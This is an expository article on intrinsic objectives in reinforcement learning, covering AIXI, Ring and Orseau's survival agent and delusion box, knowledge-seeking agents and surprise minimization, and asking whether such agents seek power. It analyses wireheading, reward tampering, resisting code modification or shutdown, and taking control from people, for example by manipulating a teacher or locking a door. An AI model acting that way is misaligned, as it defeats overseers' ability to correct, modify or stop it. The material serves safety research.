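# Empowerment, curiosity, survival and knowledge seeking: do intrinsic objectives make AI agents seek power?

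## Agents without an outside reward, and what it means to seek power

An intrinsic objective is a goal that an AI agent computes from its own history, knowledge or abilities, rather than from a task or reward set by someone else. An agent with such an objective might act to keep its own program intact, to learn how its surroundings work, or to keep many future states within reach. An early example is Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which used rules about what is interesting to guide its search. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton each proposed rewards for curiosity or exploration.

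AI safety researchers use "power" to mean the ability to bring about many different outcomes, which in practice means having resources, options and protection against shutdown. Many of them expect a capable agent to seek power as a means to almost any goal. Whether this also holds for an agent with no task, which has no obvious use for power, depends on what its objective rewards.

### The loop of action and observation

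Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent takes an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward. The agent adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

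Normally a person writes the reward function for a particular task, basing it on, for example, the score in a game or the distance to a goal. Researchers call this an extrinsic reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about the environment. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) illustrates the difference with two students who do the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other to get a good grade.

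Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are harder to separate than the homework example suggests. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that an animal's nervous system produces all of its reward signals, even those triggered by food or praise. Curiosity, meanwhile, usually needs an object in the outside world. Aubret and colleagues also give a more useful test, which is whether the reward depends on the agent's past experience. An extrinsic reward for reaching the exit of a maze is the same size on the hundredth visit as on the first, while a reward for surprise shrinks as the agent learns the maze.

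### Why researchers wanted agents without rewards

The most practical reason is that extrinsic rewards are often too rare to learn from. The standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to move between rooms and collect keys and torches, but scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that explores at random almost never completes the long sequence of moves that leads to a first reward, so it gets no feedback to learn from. A designer can add extra rewards along the way, but choosing good ones takes expert knowledge. Aubret and colleagues observe that the designer of a navigation task can reward each step toward the goal only if they already know the shortest path, which is what the agent was supposed to find.

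The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one, $r = r_{ext} + \beta\, r_{int}$. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that engineers typically fix the weight $\beta$ by hand and that its value can affect learning considerably. Curiosity is a training aid here, and success still means doing well at the task. Agents that have only the intrinsic reward matter most for the question of power.

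A second motive was autonomy. In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, Kaplan and Oudeyer start from children, who look for situations in which they can learn, and describe robots that explore without predefined tasks. Barto traces a related idea to the psychologist Robert White, who argued in 1959 that play and exploration give an animal the competence it needs for autonomy, by which he meant the extent to which an organism can bring its environment under its control. So control was part of the thinking about intrinsic motivation well before people worried about powerful AI. Barto sides with White because he thinks prediction is useful only when it helps with control. People can't change the weather, for example, but they can use a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Schmidhuber's view is nearly the reverse, that control arises from the effort to improve a predictive model. The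 disagreement matters here because an objective that scores learning and one that scores control may lead to quite different behavior, even if both are called curiosity.

The third reason is safety. An agent that maximizes an outside reward may find that the easiest way to get more reward is to take over the channel that delivers it, which researchers call wireheading. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why good evidence may not prevent this. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to infer what that is. One hypothesis is that they liked the state of the world, and another is that they liked the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that acts on it has a reason to intervene in how it receives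 reward.

Removing the outside reward removes one way to tamper with reward, but an agent can still tamper with the observations that its intrinsic reward takes as input. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate failures, and only the first depends on a reward function supplied by someone else. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) provides experimental evidence that internal rewards are also open to abuse. It used a homeostatic reward, which rewards an agent for keeping an internal variable near a set level, and proved a cap on the total reward the agent could collect. A standard learning algorithm still wireheaded the signal despite the cap.

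### AIXI, the reward-maximizing ideal

Much of the theory of intrinsic objectives starts from an idealized agent that has an outside reward. Marcus Hutter introduced this agent, AIXI, in 2000. It has unlimited computing power and no knowledge of which world it inhabits, and so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step $k$ in one line:

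$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that, when a universal computer $U$ runs them on the agent's actions, print exactly the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the agent's life ends at step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which the agent picks the best action at each step, given what it has received so far, and averages over what it might receive next.

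Suppose a lever has paid out 99 times and only two programs fit this history: a 10-bit program that generates a lever that always pays, and a 13-bit program that generates one that stops paying at the hundredth pull. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives the next payment a probability of 8/9. AIXI learns by discarding programs that no longer match the history, so if the payment doesn't arrive, it discards the shorter program for good.

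According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more, although another agent may do better in any single environment. This result depends on the choice of weights, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that for some bad choices AIXI never learns to act optimally in its true environment. AIXI is also incomputable, so it falls outside its own set of hypotheses and cannot represent itself as an object inside the world. This is a problem for any agent whose goal concerns its own survival.

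Two features of AIXI carry over to the agents that follow. First, it explores without any bonus for novelty, because reducing its uncertainty helps it earn more reward later, and it stops once it is certain enough. Second, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would arguably seek power as a means to reward, even at its creators' expense and whatever form of reward they chose. Hutter's earlier guesses about an AIXI robot were more mixed. He thought it would probably not drug itself by hacking its reward system, since death would cut its long-term reward short, but he also raised the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher.

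Wyeth and Hutter respond by letting the goal vary. Replacing the sum of rewards in the square bracket with another function of the agent's history changes what the agent pursues but leaves the mixture and the planning unchanged. Universal agents with intrinsic objectives come from this substitution.

### Four measures of information

Most objectives based on learning or influence use measures from information theory. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

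The entropy $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. A machine with ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: $D(P\|Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. If an agent predicts a fair coin and the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence of the truth from the prediction is about 0.53 bits per toss. The same formula can compare an agent's beliefs before and after an observation. If an agent gives two hypotheses even odds and then learns for certain which one is true, the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones is 1 bit.

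Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty, or entropy, of $Y$. Take a lever with two positions and a lamp that is on when the lever is up. If the agent sets the lever at random, with equal probability for each position, the lever and lamp share 1 bit. If the lamp matches the lever only 90% of the time, they share about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random, independently of the lever, they share no information, though the lamp still has 1 bit of entropy. An agent that maximizes entropy could therefore settle for watching the flickering lamp, while an agent that maximizes mutual information between its actions and what follows would gain nothing from it.

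Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. With the lamp that always follows its lever, an agent that leaves the lever up 90% of the time sends only 0.47 bits, and one that never touches the lever sends none, but the capacity is 1 bit in both cases. If the lever has four positions and each reliably lights its own lamp, the capacity is 2 bits. Capacity therefore describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's possible actions to its own later observations.

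### Power as a goal and power as a means

An AI agent's power-seeking is built-in if it seeks control or options because its objective itself scores them, and instrumental if it seeks them because they help it reach some other goal. For example, suppose two neighbors each ask the caretaker for spare keys to every room in their building. The first likes being able to open any door, so this neighbor's interest in the keys is built in. The second is looking for a lost cat, so the interest is instrumental. The two behave identically until the cat turns up, when its owner has no further reason to keep the keys.

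In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract those tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

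A small environment from Wyeth and Hutter, who use it for a different purpose, illustrates the mechanism with numbers. At every step, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The weight of a reward halves with each step. On the first step alone, the two actions have the same expected value. Over the whole future, always choosing the safe action has an expected value of 1, compared with 2/3 for always choosing the risky one. The agent gets no reward for survival itself, but it still does better by staying alive because only a surviving agent collects the later rewards.

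The search for the cat ends when the cat is found, but instrumental seeking can continue after a goal is reached. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check and recheck the count, and if it gives up nothing to get those resources, it never has a reason to stop. He also allows that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to make it easy, or for one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything. How much power an agent seeks as a means therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its goal.

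Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes self-preservation, better knowledge and reasoning, and resources. Intrinsic objectives turn items on that list into final goals, which changes how the agent values them. In the standard model of decision-making, a fact that will never change any of an agent's decisions is worth nothing, which is why AIXI eventually stops exploring. But an agent that values learning for its own sake values such a fact as much as any other it could learn. The agent may also need other items on the list as means to its final goal. For example, an agent that only wants to learn may still need to stay running, and may need electricity and instruments. We therefore need to ask of each objective whether it scores control itself, whether the agent needs control as a means to what it scores, or neither.

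## The survival agent and the delusion box

AIXI, as Hutter defined it, is separate from the world it acts on. Nothing in that world can alter its program, and it cannot tamper with its observations before it receives them. Real machines lack both protections. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) removed them one after the other and worked out how universal agents with four different goals would respond. They also defined a fifth, the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program running. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they distinguish from more rigorous theorems and proofs. Several of the arguments cover only special cases.

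### One design, four goals

The agents share a single design based on AIXI's, in which $\rho$ is the prior weight of each possible environment and $h$ is the history of actions and observations. A utility function $u(h)$ assigns a value to each history. A horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much the agent, deciding at time $t$, cares about utility at step $k$. Together they give the value of a history:

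$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The agent plans as AIXI does, but with weighted utility in place of reward. The four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$.

| Agent | Utility at a step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The reward it receives, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed distance $m$, equally |
| Goal seeker | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once | All steps, with the weight halving each time |
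| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | All steps up to distance $m$, equally |
| Knowledge seeker | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history | Only the step at distance $m$ |

The last formula rewards the agent for ruling out environments. If four environments are possible and each has a weight of 1/4, the agent's utility is −1. An observation that eliminates three of them raises it to −1/4. Only the utility at one distant step counts, so the agent loses nothing by learning slowly at first if that lets it know more by then.

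### What each agent does with the box

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world responds to the action with an observation, the box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives only the output. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau also assume that the world's response does not depend on the program, so the agent cannot be punished for fooling itself. The box stands for any shortcut that a capable agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

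A reward seeker sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. How sure of the box does it have to be? Let $P(DB)$ be the probability it gives to a box existing, and $r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB)$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P(DB)\cdot r + (1-P(DB))\cdot 1$, which generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

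$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. With that average and a probability of 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and leaving it alone at most 0.6. An agent that averages 0.9 might leave the box alone until the probability reaches about 0.91. Raising an agent's average reward can therefore delay the switch, but it won't prevent it once the agent has found the box and is nearly certain of it. The agent could also switch much earlier than the formula suggests, because both of the formula's assumptions favor leaving the box alone.

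According to LessWrong's entry on the delusion box, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Later theorists have treated the point as settled. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposes a modified AIXI, cites Ring and Orseau for the original AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

A goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box even more readily, because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of observations. If three observations are enough to signal success and the real work would take ten steps, the agent uses the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. The threshold is this low because faking the result is quicker, and the agent's horizon function halves the value of success with every step of delay.

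The delusion box lets the prediction seeker make fewer errors. A universal predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$, so it makes many errors in learning a complicated world. It takes fewer errors to conclude that there is some kind of box than to learn the particular world outside it. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ and all environments with boxes together have $2^{-20}$. The agent might then need only about 20 errors, rather than 1,000, to become convinced of the box. It then has the box print a sequence it can predict and stops observing the world.

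The knowledge seeker gains nothing from this trick. Every environment that contains a box could have produced whatever the agent tells the box to print, so the fake observations rule none of them out. To push $\rho(h)$ lower, the agent has to let real observations through. The statement covers only an ideal version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and it rules out only consistent use of the box.

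The reward seeker can use the delusion box to overwrite only its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, while the goal and prediction seekers must replace what they observe. The deluded reward seeker can therefore still watch the world for threats, which potentially makes it the most capable of the three.

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed another way to make agents resist the delusion box, which is to compute utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of from raw observations. An observation that the agent knows is forged then doesn't raise its score. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. It might, for example, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. If Hibbard is right, agents don't have to be knowledge seekers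 to resist the box.

### Code that the environment can rewrite

So far the agents have been immortal, and using the box has done them no harm. In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read an agent's code but not write it. An agent could already die in that setup, in the sense that it could change itself into something unable to pursue its utility. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* lets the environment rewrite the code as well. An action now has a third part, the agent's proposal for its own next program. The environment then returns the program that will run, which may differ from the proposal.

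When such an agent plans, it predicts what its future code would do but scores the outcome with its present utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) later examined the same arrangement in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and concluded that it makes the ability to self-modify harmless, because an agent that judges the future by its current goal has no incentive to swap that goal for an easier one. "Harmless" is meant narrowly here, since a reward seeker can still satisfy its unchanged goal with forged rewards.

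The survival agent has the simplest utility function of all. If $c_0$ is its original code and $c_t$ the code at time $t$,

$$u_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and it counts all steps up to distance $m$ equally. Any change to the code costs it utility, even a repair or an upgrade by its designers. Protection against shutdown and modification is one of the ingredients of power, and for this agent it is built in. Resources and influence over others are not in the formula, so the agent would seek them only as means.

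The agent also explores only to plan around danger, and Ring and Orseau show how it can stop exploring. In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent gives this world enough probability, it never tries action 0 again, because action 1 already yields the maximum utility. It therefore won't find out if action 0 later becomes safe or would reveal a way to avoid a greater danger. The agent will usually leave the delusion box alone too, since forged observations don't help it detect threats, although it would use the box in a world that rewrites agents that refuse to.

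Ring and Orseau's main result is that a reward seeker with a delusion box turns into a survival agent. They argue this for a special case in which the environment can change the reward seeker's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zeros. They also assume that the agent can forge its reward while still receiving the true signal in another part of the observation. A reward seeker that already knows its environment keeps the box's output at 1 while its code is intact, so it receives the maximum reward. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. Its utility is therefore 1 exactly when its code survives, as it is for the survival agent, and since the two have the same horizon, they make the same choices.

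Ring and Orseau believe, but haven't shown, that the conclusion extends to realistic reward seekers and that agents that still have to learn their environment will come to behave the same way. The equivalence depends a good deal on the simpleton printing zeros. A replacement program that did nothing except hold the box at 1 would suit a reward seeker perfectly but would count as death for a survival agent. Even so, the reward seeker would have reason to guard the box and whatever keeps it running. It would value this protection only as a means to reward, but would always need it, because every further step of reward depends on the same equipment.

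The goal seeker is a less clear case. It may look for a safe state before it uses the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. These methods would take very different amounts of power. They later group this agent with the "mere survival agents", which seems too strong because it can reach its goal only once. After one successful forgery, it has no more utility to gain and therefore no reason to survive.

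The prediction seeker has a lasting reason to avoid being replaced, since it can score a correct prediction at every step for as long as it controls the box. Ring and Orseau's argument assumes that the replacement is a simpleton that lets the world's real, hard-to-predict observations through. The agent wants to prevent this, but to anticipate it, the agent would have to look at the world and make prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this a cruel dilemma and expect that the agent may find the box quite appealing anyway.

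### Why the knowledge seeker is different

To show that knowledge seeking doesn't reduce to survival, Ring and Orseau substitute a simpler agent that earns 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If any modification of this agent leaves it observing only predictable zeros, then surprise implies that its code is intact. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can be safe and still learn nothing. A survival agent could meet its objective in a bunker indefinitely, but a knowledge seeker would soon have nothing left to learn there.

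A knowledge seeker still has to protect its code, because it needs that code to choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the agent "somewhat more timorous". Its self-preservation is purely instrumental and can conflict with its goal, which sometimes requires taking risks.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for artificial general intelligence because, of the four agents they started with, only this one behaves as its designers intended when it has access to a delusion box. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that anyone should want the agent's utility function. Nothing in $-\rho(h)$ refers to people, and an experiment that harms them can eliminate as many hypotheses as one that doesn't. People also can't use a reward to direct the agent to a useful task. The survival agent also mostly ignores the box and does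 what its designers specified, yet few people would choose it as a general-purpose AI. The argument also relies on deterministic environments, and later variants of the knowledge seeker measure learning differently to cope with noise.

### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau had to add mortality to their agents, but Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found it already present in AIXI's mathematics. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and in general no algorithm can determine which ones. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it never receives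 another observation or takes another action.

They prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like an inescapable state where every reward is zero. The reward is zero because the missing outcomes add nothing to the sum, not because a designer chose that value.

Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the sign of its rewards. An agent that knows its environment and can earn between 0.2 and 0.8 per step avoids certain death, because death is worth 0, less than any other outcome. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the possible rewards run from −0.8 to −0.2. The agent ranks its ways of staying alive just as before, but death is still worth 0 and is now the best option. Martin and colleagues prove both results, for non-negative and for negative rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, the same subtraction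 would not change the agent's behavior. Self-preservation in AIXI therefore depends on a numerical convention that a programmer might choose without much thought.

The convention would also matter for the knowledge seeker, whose utility, $-\rho(h)$, is always negative. This does no harm in Ring and Orseau's setup, where an agent's history continues to count after its code is altered. But if death ended the history at a value of zero, death would be the best possible outcome. Using $1-\rho(h)$ instead would reverse that.

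An agent that has to learn its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of dying, because it sees evidence of safety but can never observe its own death. Suppose AIXI starts with equal belief in two worlds that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of killing it at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After 20 steps, its belief in that world has fallen from 50% to about 11%, even though the next step there would be as deadly as the first. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never tried. They therefore conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that nothing could kill it. An agent that protects itself only as a means to reward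 might thus become more careless after each narrow escape.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that always wanted to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. If people kept such an agent running because it was useful, it would have the usual instrumental reason to take control from them, in this case so that it could die.

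### Agents that minimize surprise

The prediction seeker has relatives in working software and in neuroscience. Without a box that can forge its observations, an agent that wants to predict them correctly can still make the world itself more predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to do this with a method they call *SMiRL*, for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a statistical model $p_\theta$ of the states it has visited during the current episode. When it reaches a new state $s_t$, its reward is

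$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

and it then adds that state to the model. Familiar states earn more than rare ones. Because its own behavior determines what becomes familiar, the agent does best to find a situation that it can maintain and then stay in it.

This leads to skilled behavior in what Berseth and colleagues call unstable environments, where disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. In *Tetris*, new pieces keep arriving and pile up into increasingly varied boards unless the player clears them. The surprise-minimizing agent learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths, and did about as well as an agent trained on the game's true reward. In the shooting game *Doom* it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly on the same tasks. They built increasingly strange piles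 of blocks, and their humanoid jumped off the cliff. In some other games, however, agents trained only on curiosity have learned to survive.

The agents also accepted surprise early on to reduce it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the doors to a safe room changed position in every episode, so agents had to pass through unfamiliar states to find them. They learned to do this only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploration. Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that builds a shelter against the weather. The robot needs control over its surroundings only to make them predictable, and how much control it needs depends on how unpredictable they are. In a static world the same objective has trivial solutions, so Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

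### The dark room

A dark, silent room is the extreme case of a static world, and it is the standard counterexample to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which makes minimizing surprise the basis of all behavior. The principle holds that living things act and perceive to keep their free energy, an upper limit on surprise, low. In active inference, the account of action that goes with it, an organism predicts certain sensations and then acts to bring them about. Critics object that if animals only minimized surprise, they would find a dark corner and stay there.

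In a 2012 dialogue by Thornton, Friston and Clark, Friston answers that surprise depends on what the agent expects. The entropy of sensations, $H(s)$, is low in a dark room, but the theory concerns $H(s|m)$, the average surprise given the agent's model $m$. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1000 and each of eight daytime scenes a probability of about 1/8. The animal experiences about 10 bits of surprise each time it looks around the dark room, and about 3 bits outdoors, where the eight scenes turn up equally often, so it minimizes surprise by leaving. Cave-dwelling species stay in the dark because they have different models.

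In the same dialogue, Chris Thornton objects that without a rule for choosing the model, almost any behavior counts as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one does nothing because its model gives blobs a high probability, another crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges, a third wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag, and the last recognizes a pink elephant and flees. Friston replies that evolution selects the models, and accepts that the idea that agents frequent unsurprising states contains a tautology, much like the one in "survival of the fittest".

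Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Hunger doesn't solve it, they argue, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, right up to the point of starvation. And if people leave because they predict that they don't stay in dark rooms, the explanation is either false or so flexible that it fits anything they might do. The exchange that followed produced two defenses:

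- Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent concerned with long-term surprise has to minimize the free energy it expects in the future. That quantity includes a term for expected information gain, so the agent leaves the room to learn, even at the cost of more surprise now.
- In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argued that organisms hold stubbornly optimistic predictions, for example that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and act to make them true.

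Sun and Firestone objected in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that the appeal to learning never specifies how long the long term is. They also argued against the appeal to optimism by describing a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, which would meet every bodily prediction but which most people would still want to leave. If the optimistic predictions also cover friends and hikes, they look like desires under another name. People also predict things they try to prevent, such as drinking too much at a party, and a self-fulfilling prediction would make them drink more.

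This is a strong criticism of a theory of the human mind, but it matters less to an engineer, who has to choose the agent's model anyway. Berseth and colleagues loaded their *Tetris* agent's model in advance with pictures of a checkerboard, and the prediction became a goal: the agent began to arrange its blocks in that pattern. Similarly, an agent with a fixed prediction that its own program will stay intact would behave much like a survival agent, and one with a large enough term for information gain would behave more like a knowledge seeker.

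An agent that prefers the dark room could still be harmful. Someone may open the door or cut the power to the thermostat. A short-sighted agent would sit still until that happened, but one that planned far ahead and expected the interruption would have a reason to lock the door and secure its own electricity supply.

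## Universal knowledge-seeking agents

The knowledge seeker that Ring and Orseau gave a delusion box comes from a separate line of work by Laurent Orseau on agents that need no reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI can't count as fully autonomous because it relies on a "teacher" who defines its tasks through rewards. He proposed an agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses to learn. Solomonoff induction learns without acting, whereas AIXI acts to collect reward. Orseau's agent acts to learn, and its only goal is to explore its world completely.

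Orseau's 2011 agent treats any unlikely observation as knowledge, which works only in a world without randomness. Two years later he and two colleagues replaced it with an agent that can tell noise from information.

### Surprise and information

Both agents start with a set of hypotheses about which environment they are in. Let $w_\nu$ be the probability the agent gives to hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ the probability of observation $e$ if that hypothesis is true. The agent's prediction is the weighted average $\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$, the same kind of mixture that Ring and Orseau write as $\rho$.

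The entropy-seeking agent, or Shannon-KSA (for "knowledge-seeking agent"), gets more utility from an observation the less it expected it:

$$u(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e)$$

Shannon-KSA has utility $-\log \xi(e)$, where $\xi(e)$ is the probability it assigned to what it then observes. Its expected utility is the entropy of its own predictions, $H(\xi)$, so it chooses the actions whose results it finds hardest to predict. Square-KSA uses $-\xi(e)$ instead of the logarithm. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker, with utility $-\rho(h)$, is of the Square-KSA type.

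The information-seeking agent comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, who call it KL-KSA after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its utility is its information gain, the drop in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If $w_e$ stands for the agent's updated probabilities after it observes $e$,

$$u(e) = H(w) - H(w_e), \qquad \text{with expected value } \sum_\nu w_\nu\, D(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

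The expected value is high when the hypotheses make different predictions, because the observation will then favor some of them over others. A little algebra shows how the two agents are related:

$$H(\xi) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, D(\nu\,\|\,\xi)}_{\text{information}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, H(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}$$

The noise term is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The entropy seeker maximizes the sum of the noise and information terms, while KL-KSA maximizes only the information term. In a deterministic world the noise term is zero, so the two agents maximize the same quantity.

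Suppose an agent is in a room with a switch and a screen. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the switch lights a red lamp and that it lights a blue one. At every step the screen shows one of 16 patterns at random, whichever hypothesis is true.

| Action | Entropy of the observation | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch for the first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Flip the switch again | 0 bits | 0 bits |
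| Watch the screen | 4 bits | 0 bits |

KL-KSA flips the switch and then has nothing left to learn and no preference between its actions. The entropy seeker never flips the switch. If it plans ten steps ahead, it expects 40 bits from watching the screen throughout, but only 37 if it spends one step flipping the switch.

Most real observations mix information with noise. If the switch is faulty and lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, the first flip still has an entropy of 1 bit, but only about 0.53 bits of that is information. KL-KSA would flip this switch several times, and each flip would give it less information on average as it became surer of the answer.

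### An entropy seeker that avoids knowledge

An entropy seeker can be misled even when nothing it can observe is random. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example in which such an agent passes up the only informative action. The example, which Leike uses again in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), depends on the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's death.

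There are two equally likely environments and two actions. Action α ends the environment 90% of the time. Otherwise it produces a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, so the agent learns which one it is in. Action β ends the environment 50% of the time and otherwise produces a 0 in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from it.

With α, the agent gives each observation a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula yields $-2 \times 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.432$. With β, it gives the 0 a probability of 0.5, which yields 0.5, so the entropy seeker chooses β. This happens because the formula counts as knowledge part of the uncertainty about whether the environment will end.

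Leike and Hutter's remedy is to rescale the probabilities of the possible observations so that they add up to 1. Action α is then worth 1 bit and β nothing, so the agent chooses to learn. But the agent now prefers an action with a 90% chance of ending its existence to one with a 50% chance, because its calculations no longer include that chance. A technical choice about missing probability, like the sign of AIXI's rewards, can determine whether an agent considers its own death at all.

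### What the agents provably learn

In deterministic computable environments, entropy seekers and KL-KSA are both strongly asymptotically optimal, each by its own measure. That is, the value of each agent's behavior converges, with probability 1, to the best value available from the situation it has reached. KL-KSA is also asymptotically optimal in environments with randomness.

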